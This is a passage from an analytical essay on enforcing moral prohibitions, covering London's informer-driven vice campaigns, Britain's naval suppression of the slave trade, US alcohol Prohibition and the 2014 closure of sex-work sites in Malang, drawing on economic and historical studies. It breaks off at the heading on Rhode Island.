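Informers had been in danger from the start. In January 1692 a supporter of the campaign reported that its enemies planned to tell the navy's press gangs where the informers met, so that the gangs could carry them off to sea. Attackers killed two reforming constables, including Dent, in the early eighteenth century. In 1721 a magistrate leading a mob drove two informers out of a parish after they had arrested some "lewd women".

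Lawsuits did more lasting harm. Brothel keepers hired lawyers, found false witnesses and prosecuted their accusers for assault, perjury or extortion, and even a failed case drained the societies' funds. The backlash peaked after the Gin Act of 1736, which informers also enforced. Londoners attacked informers fifty-seven times while the Act was in force and beat four of them to death. Nineteen of the sixty-three most active informers faced prosecution for perjury or extortion, and courts convicted seventeen. Some of the seventeen may have been innocent, since testimony was easy to buy, but the verdicts ruined the reputation of informers generally. The societies disappear from the records in 1738.

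A new society, founded in 1757, brought more than 10,000 prosecutions. A lawsuit over the arrest of a supposed brothel keeper then cost it £300 in damages and effectively ended it in 1763. The reformers who tried again in 1787 used informers sparingly and relied more on persuasion.

### Whether London behaved better

By 1701 the societies were claiming that constables could hardly find a swearer in several streets and markets where people had once sworn day and night. Prosecutions for swearing fell from 626 in 1707–08 to 205 ten years later. Either cleaner language or a shortage of willing informers could explain the fall, and a sympathiser of the time blamed the shortage of informers. Sunday trading cases also declined, perhaps partly because Jonathan Wright, one of the busiest informers, seems to have stopped work in about 1716.

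There is little reason to think the prosecutions reduced vice much. London had roughly half a million people. If only one in a hundred swore in public, and only once a week, they would have uttered 260,000 oaths a year, against 626 prosecutions in the busiest year of the table. At that rate, a shilling fine meant an expected penalty of less than a thirtieth of a penny per oath. A woman soliciting on a street that constables watched faced a far higher risk, but she would probably move elsewhere rather than stop. A French traveller, Henri Misson, wrote that prostitutes had once kept to the area around Lincoln's Inn Fields and were now "distributed all the town over".

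Nobody independent of the prosecutors counted oaths, drunkards or prostitutes' customers, so we can't know whether vice rose or fell. The societies' lists of punishments do provide limited evidence of whether punishment stopped the people who received it. In 1699–1700 the societies recorded 1,240 punishments for 843 names. Some names were common aliases, so repeated entries may not all refer to the same person, and constables may have kept arresting women they already knew. Still, the list for 1703–04 records eleven punishments of Jane Ramsey for whoring, and her name appears several more times three years later.

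## Britain's suppression of the Atlantic slave trade

William Wilberforce, a young Member of Parliament, organised the campaign against vice that began in 1787. That year he also took up the fight in Parliament against the slave trade, and he wrote in his diary that God had set him both tasks. Few people today would want magistrates to fine people for swearing, but nearly everyone thinks Britain was right to stop ships carrying Africans into slavery.

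The two campaigns drew on much the same beliefs. Kaufmann and Pape argue in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* that most abolitionists acted less from concern for humanity in general than from a wish to reform their own country and a fear that God would punish it. The societies of the 1690s had feared the same thing. In 1774 Granville Sharp, an early abolitionist, listed slavery with lewdness and adultery among the sins that could destroy the empire. Many supporters also expected abolition to cost them money. A group of 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the trade in 1789, although they thought abolition would reduce their sales in Africa.

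One campaign now looks right and the other looks like meddling because of the conduct each targeted. Sincerity can't explain the difference, since both had sincere and frightened supporters. A slave ship held hundreds of people who had not consented to any of it, so Mill's harm principle allowed force against the trader without Devlin's argument about a common morality.

### From capture to court

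British ships had been carrying about half of the captives who crossed the Atlantic when Parliament banned British subjects from the slave trade in 1807. The navy sent its first few patrol ships to West Africa the next year. The 1807 Act offered their crews a bounty, known as head money, of up to £40 for each man they rescued, £30 for each woman and £10 for each child. A captain who caught a slave ship sent it to a court. If the court condemned the ship, clerks registered the captives, whom they later called "Liberated Africans".

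In peacetime the navy had no general right to stop foreign merchant ships, so Britain had to negotiate a search treaty with each country. *The Adjudication of Slave Ship Captures, Coercive Intervention, and Value Exchange* (Richards, 2020) describes the courts of mixed commission that enforced these treaties. Each country supplied one judge and one arbitrator. The busiest courts sat in Freetown, in the British colony of Sierra Leone, and others sat in foreign ports such as Havana and Rio de Janeiro. *The Diaspora of Africans Liberated from Slave Ships in the Nineteenth Century* (Domingues da Silva, Eltis and colleagues, 2014) counts 567 ships condemned by the mixed courts and 84,700 Africans freed. British admiralty courts, which had no foreign judges, freed another 75,600.

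Slave traders exploited the gaps between treaties, often by changing flags. The United States banned slave imports in 1808 but did almost nothing until 1862 to keep slavers from using its flag. A treaty with Portugal left most of the trade south of the equator legal until 1830. The early treaties let the Royal Navy seize a ship only if it had captives on board. From 1835 Britain persuaded Spain, and later others, to accept equipment such as shackles as evidence of slave trading. Where negotiation failed, Parliament acted alone. An Act of 1839 authorised the navy to take Portuguese slave ships before British courts, and the Aberdeen Act of 1845 did the same for Brazilian ones.

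The slave trade had victims, but they could seldom report it because they were held captive, so the navy had to search for slave ships, much as police have to search for morals offences. Once it found a ship, however, it had hundreds of witnesses with strong reasons to testify. In December 1844 Tom Peters, William Mering and John Sharp swore before a magistrate in Freetown that slave traders had bought them for the second time. The navy had rescued all three once before, and they had later left the colony to find work. A Spanish dealer named Louis ignored their protests that they were British subjects and put them on the *Engañador* with 345 other captives. A British ship caught it early in the voyage. After reading the men's statements, the governor sent warships to demand redress from local chiefs.

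### Four decades of displacement

The database SlaveVoyages' *Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade* gives estimates of how many captives left Africa under each flag.

| Years | British | Portuguese or Brazilian | Spanish or Uruguayan | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1776–1800 | 748,612 | 673,167 | 6,415 | 2,008,670 |
| 1801–1825 | 283,959 | 1,160,601 | 168,087 | 1,876,992 |
| 1826–1850 | 0 | 1,299,969 | 400,728 | 1,770,978 |
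| 1851–1866 | 0 | 9,309 | 215,824 | 225,609 |

Britain evidently could stop ships under its own flag, though Britons who invested in foreign voyages wouldn't appear in these figures. But other countries' ships took over most of the business, and the total hardly fell until after 1850.

Domingues da Silva and colleagues estimate that 2.8 million captives were landed in the Americas after 1807. All navies combined stopped fewer than a quarter of about 9,000 slaving voyages, and two-thirds of the ships they stopped had no captives aboard at the time. They rescued about 181,000 people, roughly 6 per cent of those slavers carried off. Excluding voyages that were still legal would roughly double that share.

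A merchant could absorb a risk of that size. Suppose he sends out four ships at £5,000 each and loses one. He breaks even if each of the other three brings in about £6,700. Slave prices reached record levels in the trade's last years (Eltis, 2007, *A Brief Overview of the Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade*), so successful voyages could pay for the losses, much as they did for American alcohol smugglers in the 1920s.

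### The cost to Britain

At the campaign's height, around 1850, more than 14 per cent of the Royal Navy's fleet was on anti-slavery patrol, according to research by Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan summarised in Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). Disease killed many of the sailors. Full Fact's *Royal Navy sailors died while preventing the slave trade* estimates about 2,000 deaths in the West Africa Squadron between 1825 and 1865, far below the popular claim of 17,000 to 20,000 naval deaths. Kaufmann and Pape put British deaths at 5,000 because they also count soldiers, officials and other squadrons.

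Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the campaign cost Britain 1.78 per cent of its national income every year for sixty years. Patrols, courts and diplomacy account for only 0.05 per cent of national income. Most of the rest is money that Britain would have made if it had not suppressed the trade, including 0.55 per cent from selling slaves and supplying slave traders and 0.54 per cent from exports to its own slave colonies. This lost income was not a cost of enforcement, but it belongs in the total because Kaufmann and Pape set out to measure how much Britons were willing to give up for a moral cause.

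### What happened to the captives

The patrols also harmed some of the people they were meant to save. Diaries and reports of the time describe captives in danger of being thrown overboard when a warship approached. According to Forces News, the navy could not seize a ship with no captives aboard, so murdering them destroyed the evidence. Better ships halved Atlantic crossing times during the nineteenth century, but the death rate stayed high, which Eltis blames on the trade's illegality.

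After the British navy captured a slave ship, the enslaved people aboard still had to sail to the court at Freetown. From Bonny, in what is now Nigeria, that could take almost as long as sailing to the eastern Caribbean. On one captured ship, the *Ana Maria*, eighty people died during a journey of forty-nine days.

Those who survived had only limited freedom. The 1807 Act required them to join the armed forces or serve an apprenticeship of up to fourteen years. Thomas Perronet Thompson, who became governor of Sierra Leone in 1808, called the apprenticeships slavery and cancelled the first ones, but then presided over several hundred more.

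How people were treated after their rescue depended mostly on where they landed. Sierra Leone had spare land and no plantation economy, and by 1818 only 9 per cent of the Liberated Africans there were apprentices, nearly all of them children. Most lived in villages of their own, and many who came from nearby walked home. The army was harder to avoid, and took 2,211 of the 7,833 people who arrived before 1816. In the Bahamas and Tortola, fourteen years of unpaid work was normal until 1828. Officials in Cuba hired people out in conditions that Domingues da Silva and colleagues judge worse than slavery in one respect, because slaves there could buy their freedom and Liberated Africans could not. One squadron commander illegally sent 107 rescued people to work on his own sugar estate in Trinidad, and nobody challenged him.

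After Britain freed its colonial slaves in the 1830s, many of them left the plantations, and planters wanted replacements. Between 1842 and 1863, British officials shipped more than 30,000 rescued Africans to the Caribbean, cutting off food to those who refused to go. If the whole campaign against the slave trade was meant to recruit labour, it was a poor way to do so, partly because so many Africans resisted. Britain had some control over what happened to 156,000 rescued people, and fewer than a third of them ever worked in the export economy of the British Caribbean.

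### Why the Brazilian trade collapsed

Brazil promised Britain in an 1826 treaty to end slave imports and banned them in 1831, but its officials enforced the ban only briefly. Traders to the province of Pernambuco switched to smaller ships and landed captives on beaches beside the plantations. The Aberdeen Act put more of their ships at risk of seizure from 1845, but the trade continued.

The Brazilian slave trade then collapsed within about two years. British warships moved into Brazilian waters and blockaded Rio de Janeiro in 1850. Brazil passed a new law that year, and its authorities began arresting slavers at the end of the year. The number of captives leaving Africa for all destinations fell from an average of 50,000 a year in the 1840s to 16,000 in the 1850s. Purchases by Cuba, the last large buyer, did not make up the difference.

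Historians disagree about how much credit Britain deserves for ending the trade. Gwee and Tan find that the patrols were at best modestly successful and that Brazil's law had the largest effect, though they think the Aberdeen Act helped to bring it about. Eltis argues that naval action could never have stopped the trade unless governments in the exporting or importing regions also intervened. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 per cent of the trade, but that figure includes Brazil's decision, which they attribute to British coercion. The Lowcountry Digital History Initiative says that domestic reformers forced the change with help from the blockade.

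The sequence of events favours this last view. The law of 1831 failed because officials would not enforce it, and five years of seizures under the Aberdeen Act failed while the Brazilian government tolerated the trade. Enforcement at sea and on land succeeded when the two were combined. Officials on land mattered so much because a warship had to find one vessel in an ocean, while the police could wait where captives came ashore and could arrest the merchant who had paid for the voyage. Nobody can know whether Brazil's reformers would have won a few years later without the blockade.

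Brazilian planters complied with the ban on the slave trade without much conviction that the trade was wrong, and they went on owning slaves until 1888. They kept complying because their own government now backed the ban.

### Suppression and empire

French and American critics suspected early on that Britain wanted search rights in order to control the seas. Historians now make a broader argument, summarised by Richards, that British officials divided the world into "civilised" and "barbaric" peoples and came to believe that ending the slave trade required political and commercial control of West Africa. Britain attacked Lagos in 1851 and annexed it in 1861. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) argues that the anti-slavery treaties gave rise to a new idea of armed intervention, which was later used to justify other "civilising" campaigns.

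Kaufmann and Pape reply that Britain gained almost nothing from the campaign at the time. Trade with Africa did not grow as some abolitionists had promised, and the naval bases there were thousands of miles from the important sea routes. The bases became useful in the European scramble for African territory in the 1880s, which nobody could have foreseen in 1807.

That is a good answer to the claim that Britain suppressed the trade for profit, but it doesn't answer the claim that suppression made conquest easier. A government can send warships to Africa for moral reasons, and its officials can then use them for other purposes. In the case of Tom Peters and his companions, a rescue at sea led within weeks to armed demands on African rulers.

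### Acting for victims

The case for fining swearers in London rested on deterrence, because fining one did little for anyone if a thousand others went on swearing. The naval patrols had a second justification. When the navy captured a loaded slave ship, the people aboard escaped being sold to a plantation, even if the capture deterred no other trader. Enforcement that reaches only 6 per cent of victims may therefore still be worthwhile, which no study of drinking or gambling could show. Proposals to limit preventive machines to the gravest wrongs rest on the same reasoning.

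The strength of this case depends on how much the enforcement harmed other victims. If about half of the later trade was illegal, slavers carried some 1.5 million people illegally. Nobody knows how many extra deaths the effort to evade capture caused, but two for every hundred people carried would be 30,000, compared with 181,000 people rescued, many of whom went into forced labour anyway. Most people would still consider the campaign justified at that rate, but perhaps not at ten in a hundred. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* concludes that even a good cause of this kind requires using force sparingly.

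Victims can also say whether the help is any good. In 1812 six Africans aboard a captured ship, the *S Miguel Triunfante*, told the court that they were free men who had never been slaves and asked it not to enter them in the register, and the court agreed. But by the 1840s British officials were often deciding to send rescued people to the Caribbean before they had left the slave ship.

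## Alcohol Prohibition in the United States

From January 1920 to December 1933, the United States banned the trade in alcoholic drink nationwide. Customers of illegal bars hoped the police would stay away, unlike the captives on slave ships, who wanted the navy to find them. The evidence indicates that drinking fell during Prohibition, although many people now remember the policy as one that failed in every respect and even made Americans drink more. The end of the ban also seems to have raised infant deaths. But bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, grew rich, and their money corrupted many of the people responsible for stopping them.

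The Protestant churches behind the campaign regarded drinking as a sin, but campaigners were also concerned about its victims. The *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931), by the National Commission on Law Observance and Enforcement (known as the Wickersham Commission), describes saloons (licensed bars) near factory entrances, where workers got drunk and spent most of their wages before going home. Brewers and wholesalers controlled most saloons and pressed the keepers to sell more, and liquor money corrupted the police. Mill's harm principle would allow a state to act against some of this, but not to stop a man from having a glass of beer with his dinner.

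### What the law banned and allowed

The Eighteenth Amendment banned making, selling, transporting, importing and exporting "intoxicating liquors" for use as drinks, but it did not ban buying or drinking them. The National Prohibition Act of October 1919, usually called the Volstead Act, set out the detailed rules. It defined any drink with at least 0.5 per cent alcohol as intoxicating, so the ban covered ordinary beer as well as whisky.

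The exceptions were generous. People could keep lawfully obtained liquor at home for themselves, their families and their guests, which favoured anyone rich enough to stock up before the ban began. Doctors could prescribe alcohol, churches could use wine, and factories could use industrial alcohol. Families could make cider and fruit juice, which had to be "non-intoxicating" but were exempt from the half-per-cent limit.

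A first offence of illegally making or selling alcohol carried a fine of up to $1,000 or six months in prison. In 1929 Congress raised the maximum to $10,000 and five years. Buyers faced no federal penalty, so a customer could testify against a seller without confessing to a crime. Some supporters of the law wanted to punish buyers too, but most members of the Wickersham Commission thought this would flood the courts with petty cases, make sellers harder to detect and encourage informers. They also advised against rewarding enforcement with a share of the fines, because this had nearly always turned out badly.

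### A small and unstable force

Congress assigned Prohibition enforcement to the Bureau of Internal Revenue, the Treasury's tax collection agency. The federal Prohibition service had 1,512 enforcement staff in 1920 and 2,836 in 1930, or about one for every 42,000 Americans. When Lincoln Andrews, a retired general, took charge in April 1925, he had 280 men to watch the land borders with Canada and Mexico, or one for every thirteen miles if all of them were on duty at once.

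Politicians handed out Prohibition agents' jobs as favours, and most agents in 1920 earned between $1,200 and $2,000 a year. They received no special training until 1927. That year Congress put them under civil service rules, and 59 per cent of those who sat the qualifying examination failed it. According to the Wickersham Commission, about 40 per cent of the enforcement staff had to be replaced in an average year.

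Congress had expected state and local police to do much of the enforcement, but many left it to the federal government, even in places where voters supported the law. Federal liquor prosecutions increased sevenfold in the first five years, and the courts coped by offering small fines to people who pleaded guilty. In the year to June 1930, about 41 per cent of federal court convictions led to some form of imprisonment, but in three crowded city districts the share was between 4 and 6 per cent. If a seller in one of those cities had a 5 per cent chance of conviction in any year, his chance of going to prison that year was about one in 400, and he could treat the fines as a business expense.

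Enforcement was also uneven. The Wickersham Commission observed that agents could padlock a speakeasy, or illegal bar, much more easily than a large hotel with influential owners. Agents could stop the open sale of beer, which working men drank, but could do little about whisky in private homes and clubs. Workers resented hearing about the benefits of sobriety from employers who drank.

### Whether Americans drank less

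Nobody recorded illegal sales, so the usual proxy for drinking is the death rate from cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver that alcohol causes in most cases. It responds slowly. Cirrhosis usually follows years of heavy drinking, but the liver can recover if the drinking stops, and people who have given up seldom die of it. In theory, then, a sudden fall in drinking should lower the death rate quickly, while a rise may take years to show. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, looked for this difference in sixteen countries and found only mild signs of it, though they did find long delays. In their American estimates, roughly

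c(t) = 0.87 × c(t − 1) + other influences

where c(t) is the number of cirrhosis deaths per 100,000 people in year t. If drinking fell once and stayed down, a death rate that behaved like this would show only 13 per cent of its eventual fall in the first year and about half by the fifth.

The cirrhosis rate had been falling since 1908 and had almost reached its low point by 1919, before Prohibition began, so a simple comparison of averages overstates the ban's effect. The rate averaged 7.3 from 1920 to 1933 and 11.5 over the rest of the period from 1900 to 1997, and several writers have credited Prohibition with cutting it by half. State prohibition laws do not explain the early fall, because the steepest declines came in states without them, such as New York and Pennsylvania. Wartime limits on distilling and brewing and the collapse of immigration may have contributed, and the influenza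 of 1918 may have killed people who would otherwise have died of cirrhosis.

Dills and Miron estimated what the cirrhosis death rate would have been without national Prohibition, allowing for taxes, incomes, the age of the population and other influences. They included the British cirrhosis rate to account for changes in attitudes to drink that both countries shared. They concluded that Prohibition reduced cirrhosis deaths by about 10 to 20 per cent. Their estimates averaged a 12.6 per cent fall but ranged from a 31 per cent fall to a 21 per cent rise, so the direction of the effect is less certain than their conclusion suggests.

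Miron had been even more sceptical a few years earlier. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) found that the ban had a "modest and possibly even a positive effect", meaning that it may have slightly increased drinking. Miron offered three explanations: drinkers may care little about price, the ban may have made alcohol more attractive, or the price may not have risen much. He thought the data gave some support to the last.

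The rise in alcohol prices during Prohibition is less certain than most accounts suggest. Writers often put it at around fivefold, but Dills and Miron point out that the original comparisons ignored general inflation of about 75 per cent. Adjusted for that inflation, a drink that went from 10 cents to 50 would have cost about 29 cents, a little under three times the original price. Some recorded prices were lower than before the ban, and buyers had a strong incentive to look for them.

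These findings seem to conflict with a series that Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel published in 1991, partly because the two measure different things. The series estimates how much people drank, whereas the later studies try to isolate how much of the change the ban caused. Using deaths, arrests and mental hospital admissions, Miron and Zwiebel estimated that drinking fell to about 30 per cent of its earlier level when Prohibition began, then recovered to between 60 and 70 per cent over the next several years. Dills and Miron estimate that a 10 per cent fall in drinking goes with a 4 to 7 per cent fall in cirrhosis deaths. If deaths fell by 15 per cent, drinking would have fallen by between 21 and 38 per cent, which overlaps with the 30 to 40 per cent fall that remained in the 1991 series after the recovery.

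García-Jimeno (2016), in *The Political Economy of Moral Conflict*, used a different method and estimated that the alcohol market recovered to 60 per cent of its old size as cities relaxed enforcement. Sales after repeal also suggest a real decline in drinking. Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka (2020), in *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, report that Americans bought 37 per cent as much alcohol per head in 1934 as at the peak in 1910. Purchases per head did not pass the 1910 level until the 1970s. The 1934 figure leaves out whatever bootleggers still sold, and the Depression had left people with less to spend, but the figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that Americans came to drink more under Prohibition.

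So drinking probably fell by well over half at first and by about a third in the later years, and the ban caused only part of the decline. The popular impression that everyone drank may come in good part from New York and Chicago. Jacks and colleagues suggest that newspapers and films based in the largest cities, which may hardly have been dry at all, shaped how Americans remember the period. The Wickersham Commission found that business and professional families drank in open disregard of the law, but also that very large numbers of people consistently obeyed it.

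### Deaths and violence

Many employers told the commission that fewer workers missed work on Mondays and that those who came worked better. Trade unionists replied that shorter hours and better pay explained the change. Social workers in most places agreed that the families they visited lived better than before. The commission accepted both gains as real, but attributed them more to closing the saloons than to stopping people from drinking. It thought medical progress made the public health figures inconclusive.

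Repeal later gave economists a better test, because it did not happen everywhere at once. When the Twenty-first Amendment ended national Prohibition in December 1933, states could keep their own bans, and many let counties or cities decide by vote. Jacks and colleagues collected death records for 1933 to 1936 from 946 cities with populations between 10,000 and 400,000. They compared the change in deaths in cities that allowed alcohol sales with the change in cities that stayed dry. Suppose homicides fall from 20 to 16 in the cities that allowed sales and from 20 to 19 in the dry cities. By this method, repeal accounts for three of the four fewer killings, since homicides would probably have fallen by one anyway.

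They found that allowing sales reduced homicides by 14.7 per cent and deaths from "other accidents" by 10.1 per cent. The second category includes poisoning by bad alcohol, but also lightning strikes and snake bites. Car accidents, suicides and deaths from cirrhosis did not clearly change, though one would not expect cirrhosis deaths to change over so few years.

A city that votes to allow alcohol sales may differ from one that votes against them in ways that also affect violence, so Jacks and colleagues looked separately at cities where a state law had made the decision. Homicides fell there too. When they controlled for anything that affected a whole state in a given year, the estimates for homicides and accidents stayed negative but were no longer statistically significant. The findings are good but not conclusive evidence that legal sale made cities safer.

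Similarly, García-Jimeno attributes a 15 per cent rise in the homicide rate to the enforcement of Prohibition. The most likely reason is that bootleggers could not sue partners who cheated them, and could use guns to take customers from rivals, whereas legal brewers would advertise. However, Jacks and colleagues cite work by Owens that found no decisive increase in homicide overall, although the victims' ages changed in a way consistent with fighting over illegal markets.

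Jacks and colleagues calculate that repeal prevented about 3,400 urban deaths a year nationwide, most of them accidental. They compare this with their earlier study of infant mortality, which found that deaths rose by 2.4 per 1,000 live births in counties that allowed alcohol, and by slightly more in dry counties next to wet ones. That amounts to nearly 4,500 extra infant deaths a year. On these numbers, repeal caused about 1,100 more deaths a year than it prevented.

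The balance is uncertain because only the infant study covers rural areas, and neither study counts deaths from diseases that take decades to develop. Still, the infant deaths complicate the view that Prohibition was simply an attack on private pleasure. Babies do not choose whether the adults around them drink, so their deaths count as harm to others even by Mill's standard.

### Stronger drink and poisoned alcohol

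Smuggling profits were large enough to absorb heavy losses. The Wickersham Commission reported that an organised gang could make money if it landed one boatload in five. If each load cost $1,000 to buy and ship, the one that landed had to bring in more than $5,000 for the gang to profit. Slave traders had also relied on successful voyages to cover their losses, though they lost a much smaller share.

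Enforcement also moved the trade around. When federal agencies began working together at Detroit, smuggling across the river there dropped sharply but rose by even more elsewhere along the river. Canadian whisky exports to St Pierre and Miquelon, two small French islands off Newfoundland, almost quadrupled in five years. This was more than the islanders could have drunk, so some of it was presumably smuggled into the United States.

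The ban gave sellers a reason to prefer spirits to beer. In the years before the First World War, Americans drank about 20 gallons of beer and 1.5 gallons of spirits per head each year. Beer supplied around two-thirds of that alcohol, even though spirits are six or seven times as strong. A smuggler would need six or seven truckloads of beer to deliver as much alcohol as one truckload of whisky, and agents might stop any of them. Drinkers who had to hide their alcohol also had a reason to choose spirits, because they took up less space.

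The commission noticed people drinking spirits in places where custom had once forbidden it. This was an impression rather than a measurement, but it fits the incentives. Some members of the public proposed legalising weak beer to draw drinkers away from whisky. The commission doubted this would work, partly because illegal liquor had given people a taste for something stronger.

Industrial alcohol was the main source of bootleg liquor in the mid-1920s. Since 1906, American factories had been able to buy alcohol free of the tax on spirits if the producer first added substances that made it unfit to drink, a process called denaturing. Complete denaturing spoiled the alcohol for many products, so some industries used milder formulas. Bootleggers set up sham businesses to obtain this alcohol and hired chemists to remove the added substances. The government estimated that about 9 million gallons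 of it was diverted from legal use in the year to June 1930, while one statistician estimated 15 million.

Denaturing was a kind of prevention system that did not need the drinker's cooperation, unlike the drugs that doctors later offered to alcoholics to make drinking unpleasant. When the chemists failed to remove all the denaturants, customers swallowed what remained. Jacks and colleagues repeat a claim that alcohol adulterated on federal orders killed 10,000 people during Prohibition. That would be about 700 a year, which is compatible with their finding on accidental deaths, but their category is too broad to confirm it.

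The danger fell mainly on the poor. The Wickersham Commission noted that the wealthy could generally get pure liquor, while people with less money had to risk the reworked kind. A measure meant to protect drinkers from alcohol thus exposed some of them to something worse.

### Agents for sale

A Prohibition agent in 1930 started on $2,300 a year, about $190 a month. If a bootlegger expected to make $5,000 on a truckload, he could offer the agent several months' pay to ignore the shipment and still make a good profit. The Wickersham Commission published the number of federal staff dismissed for cause, a category that covered bribery, extortion, theft, forgery and breaking the Prohibition law.

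| Year | Enforcement staff | Dismissed for cause | Dismissals per 100 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 1,512 | 30 | 2.0 |
| 1921 | 1,372 | 194 | 14.1 |
| 1922 | 2,435 | 158 | 6.5 |
| 1923 | 2,012 | 197 | 9.8 |
| 1924 | 1,939 | 159 | 8.2 |
| 1925 | 2,320 | 182 | 7.8 |
| 1926 | 2,150 | 108 | 5.0 |
| 1927 | 2,577 | 196 | 7.6 |
| 1928 | 2,355 | 197 | 8.4 |
| 1929 | 2,784 | 98 | 3.5 |
| 1930 | 2,836 | 85 | 3.0 |

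The dismissals add up to 1,604, or about one for every eleven appointments the service had made. This is a poor guide to how many agents took bribes, because some people were dismissed for other reasons and many bribes must have gone undetected. Criminal convictions were much rarer. The Wickersham Commission records only 148 between January 1920 and March 1926, including some for drunkenness.

The drop after 1928 came as the slow replacement of agents who had failed the civil service test was ending, so better recruitment probably helped. But poor recruitment can't have been the whole problem, because corruption also appeared in federal services that had previously been above suspicion. Outside the federal government, local politicians collected regular payments from the liquor trade, and in some towns the police and prosecutors joined the conspiracy. Officials could extort money as well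 as take bribes, as police officers who deal with prostitutes have long been able to do.

### How Americans changed their minds

The people who voted for the Eighteenth Amendment disagreed about its purpose. Some wanted everyone to stop drinking, while others wanted only to close the saloons and did not object to moderate drinking. The Wickersham Commission thought that much of the second group became indifferent or hostile to the law once the saloons had closed. The limit of half a per cent alcohol annoyed people who knew that beer slightly above it could not make anyone drunk. People also resented illegal searches and shootings by agents, and the prohibitionists who publicly approved of them. Meanwhile, the organisations that had campaigned for the law largely stopped trying to persuade people and relied on the government to enforce it.

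García-Jimeno explains the change with a model of how communities learn. In the model, how strictly a city enforces the law depends on residents' moral views about alcohol, which change slowly, and their beliefs about what a ban will do to crime, which can change fast. Residents then see what happens to the homicide rate, revise their beliefs, and choose a new level of enforcement.

Such a change can happen faster than people expect. Suppose a town thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Prohibition causes crime. It expects homicides to rise in seven years out of ten if the ban causes crime, and in three out of ten if it does not. After one year of rising homicides, the town should raise its estimate to 21 per cent. After three such years in a row, it should raise it to 59 per cent, even if nobody's opinion of drinking has changed.

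In a draft of the study, García-Jimeno (2011) fitted the model to city records of homicides, police spending, drunkenness arrests and local votes on alcohol between 1911 and 1936. He found that people of nearly all moral views began with very optimistic beliefs about the ban. Between the 1910s and the years after Prohibition began, average support for legal alcohol in these votes rose by about 30 percentage points in the Northeast, 20 in the Midwest and West, and 10 in the South. Stricter enforcement increased the killings that came with the ban, but it also helped people learn the ban's effects sooner. The model therefore implies that more sceptical communities would have enforced the law less, suffered less violence and taken longer to turn against it.

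John D. Rockefeller, a prominent prohibitionist, publicly turned against Prohibition. He complained that "the speakeasy has replaced the saloon" and that crime was higher than ever before. He also believed that drinking had generally increased, a mistake that shows people can draw the wrong conclusion from a visible failure.

Repeal had other causes besides learning about crime. New York had abolished its own enforcement law in 1923, well before violence peaked, because so many of its voters had never wanted the ban. Then the Depression wrecked public finances. Jacks and colleagues note that brewing and distilling had provided 35 per cent of federal revenue in 1914, and some very rich Americans paid for the repeal campaign, hoping to avoid higher taxes. García-Jimeno's model cannot fully separate these motives because it is built on the assumption that people learn from homicides.

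Officials were slower to admit the problem. In January 1931 the Wickersham Commission concluded that the country was not adequately observing or enforcing Prohibition, and its members disagreed about whether the law could ever be enforced. The commission still opposed outright repeal, and the White House stressed that opposition in a summary it released the day before the report came out. Hoover (1931), then president, praised the report as "temperate and judicial".

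One comparison in that report suggests why public support mattered so much. Narcotics smugglers also made enormous profits, and narcotics were easier to hide than liquor. Yet the commissioners thought the drug laws caused far less trouble because almost everybody agreed with them. The report probably made drug enforcement sound easier than it was, but public attitudes did differ. Alcohol bans also lasted longest where people wanted them. In 1935, two years after repeal, eight states and nearly a third of American counties still prohibited alcohol sales.

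## Police and the sex trade

The effects of bans on selling sex have been easier to isolate than those of Prohibition, because one Indonesian district introduced a ban without warning and one American state let its ban lapse by mistake, while nearby places kept their old rules. The sex trade also shows how officers who police a morals offence come to make money from it.

### The closures in Malang

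Indonesian national law does not directly address sex work, and officials in most places tolerated it. Malang, a district of East Java, had six formal worksites, where women lived and worked together and paid fees for water, electricity and security. The women had to have monthly health checks, and charities and the local health ministry often supplied free condoms. In July 2014 the district government announced that it would close all six sites on 28 November as a "birthday present" to Malang. It argued that every religion forbids sex work. It set aside no money to help the sites turn to other business.

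Cameron, Seager and Shah (2020), in *Crimes Against Morality*, could measure the effects of the closures because they were already in Malang to test savings products. They had chosen Malang because nobody expected closures there. By March 2014 they had interviewed 505 sex workers and 300 clients at seventeen worksites in Malang and two neighbouring districts, Pasuruan and Batu. They returned after the closures and compared the change at the six closed sites with the change at the other eleven, much as economists compared wet and dry cities after Prohibition. They also tested women for sexually transmitted infections in September 2014 and a year later, so the main result does not depend on self-reports.

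The closures raised the share of women with an infection by 27 percentage points, from 46 per cent. Among women who took part both before and after, the rise was 21 points, so the arrival of different women can't explain it. The women also did not see more clients than before.

The most likely cause is a shortage of condoms. The health ministry stopped its regular examinations and free supplies at the closed sites, and at one of them karaoke advertisements replaced signs that had told clients to use condoms. Women at the closed sites were 52 percentage points less likely to have a condom when interviewers asked to see one. Condom prices more than tripled, partly because somebody now had to travel to buy them. Clients reported a 61-point fall in condom use. The women reported a fall of only 12 points, which could be due to chance, so the size of the drop is less certain than its direction.

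The study has some weaknesses. All six closed sites were in one district, and they had started with more condom use and fewer infections than the others, which left more room for both to worsen. The main follow-up sample includes only 144 of the original 505 women, because many had left sex work or moved away. But at the closed sites, the women who dropped out had a higher infection rate at the start than those who stayed, so their absence probably made the rise in infections look smaller.

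Most of the women who left sex work at the closed sites returned to their home villages, and 28 per cent had no job. They earned less than women who had left the other sites by choice. Mothers from the closed sites were also more likely to say that their children had less money for school or had started work to support the family. Cameron and colleagues collected most of the information about children only after the closures, so this evidence is weaker than that from the infection tests.

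The number of women at the closed sites fell by about half within months, and hardly any of them moved to other sites. By October 2019, however, the total number of sex workers in the area had returned to its original level. The closed sites had only partly recovered, but new women had started working at informal sites, such as railway lines and markets, where clients were now looking. The share of women at informal sites had grown from 10 to 29 per cent. Data from 2015 alone would have suggested that the ban had shrunk the trade with little displacement.

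This recovery reversed the ban's effect on public health. Cameron and colleagues calculate that while the market was 60 per cent smaller, a man's chance of catching an infection fell by 37 per cent. Once the market recovered, his chance was between 22 and 59 per cent higher than it would have been without the ban, depending on how much the trade would otherwise have grown. They assumed that infection rates and condom use in 2019 were the same as in 2015, and did not test anyone again.

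### Rhode Island's mistake

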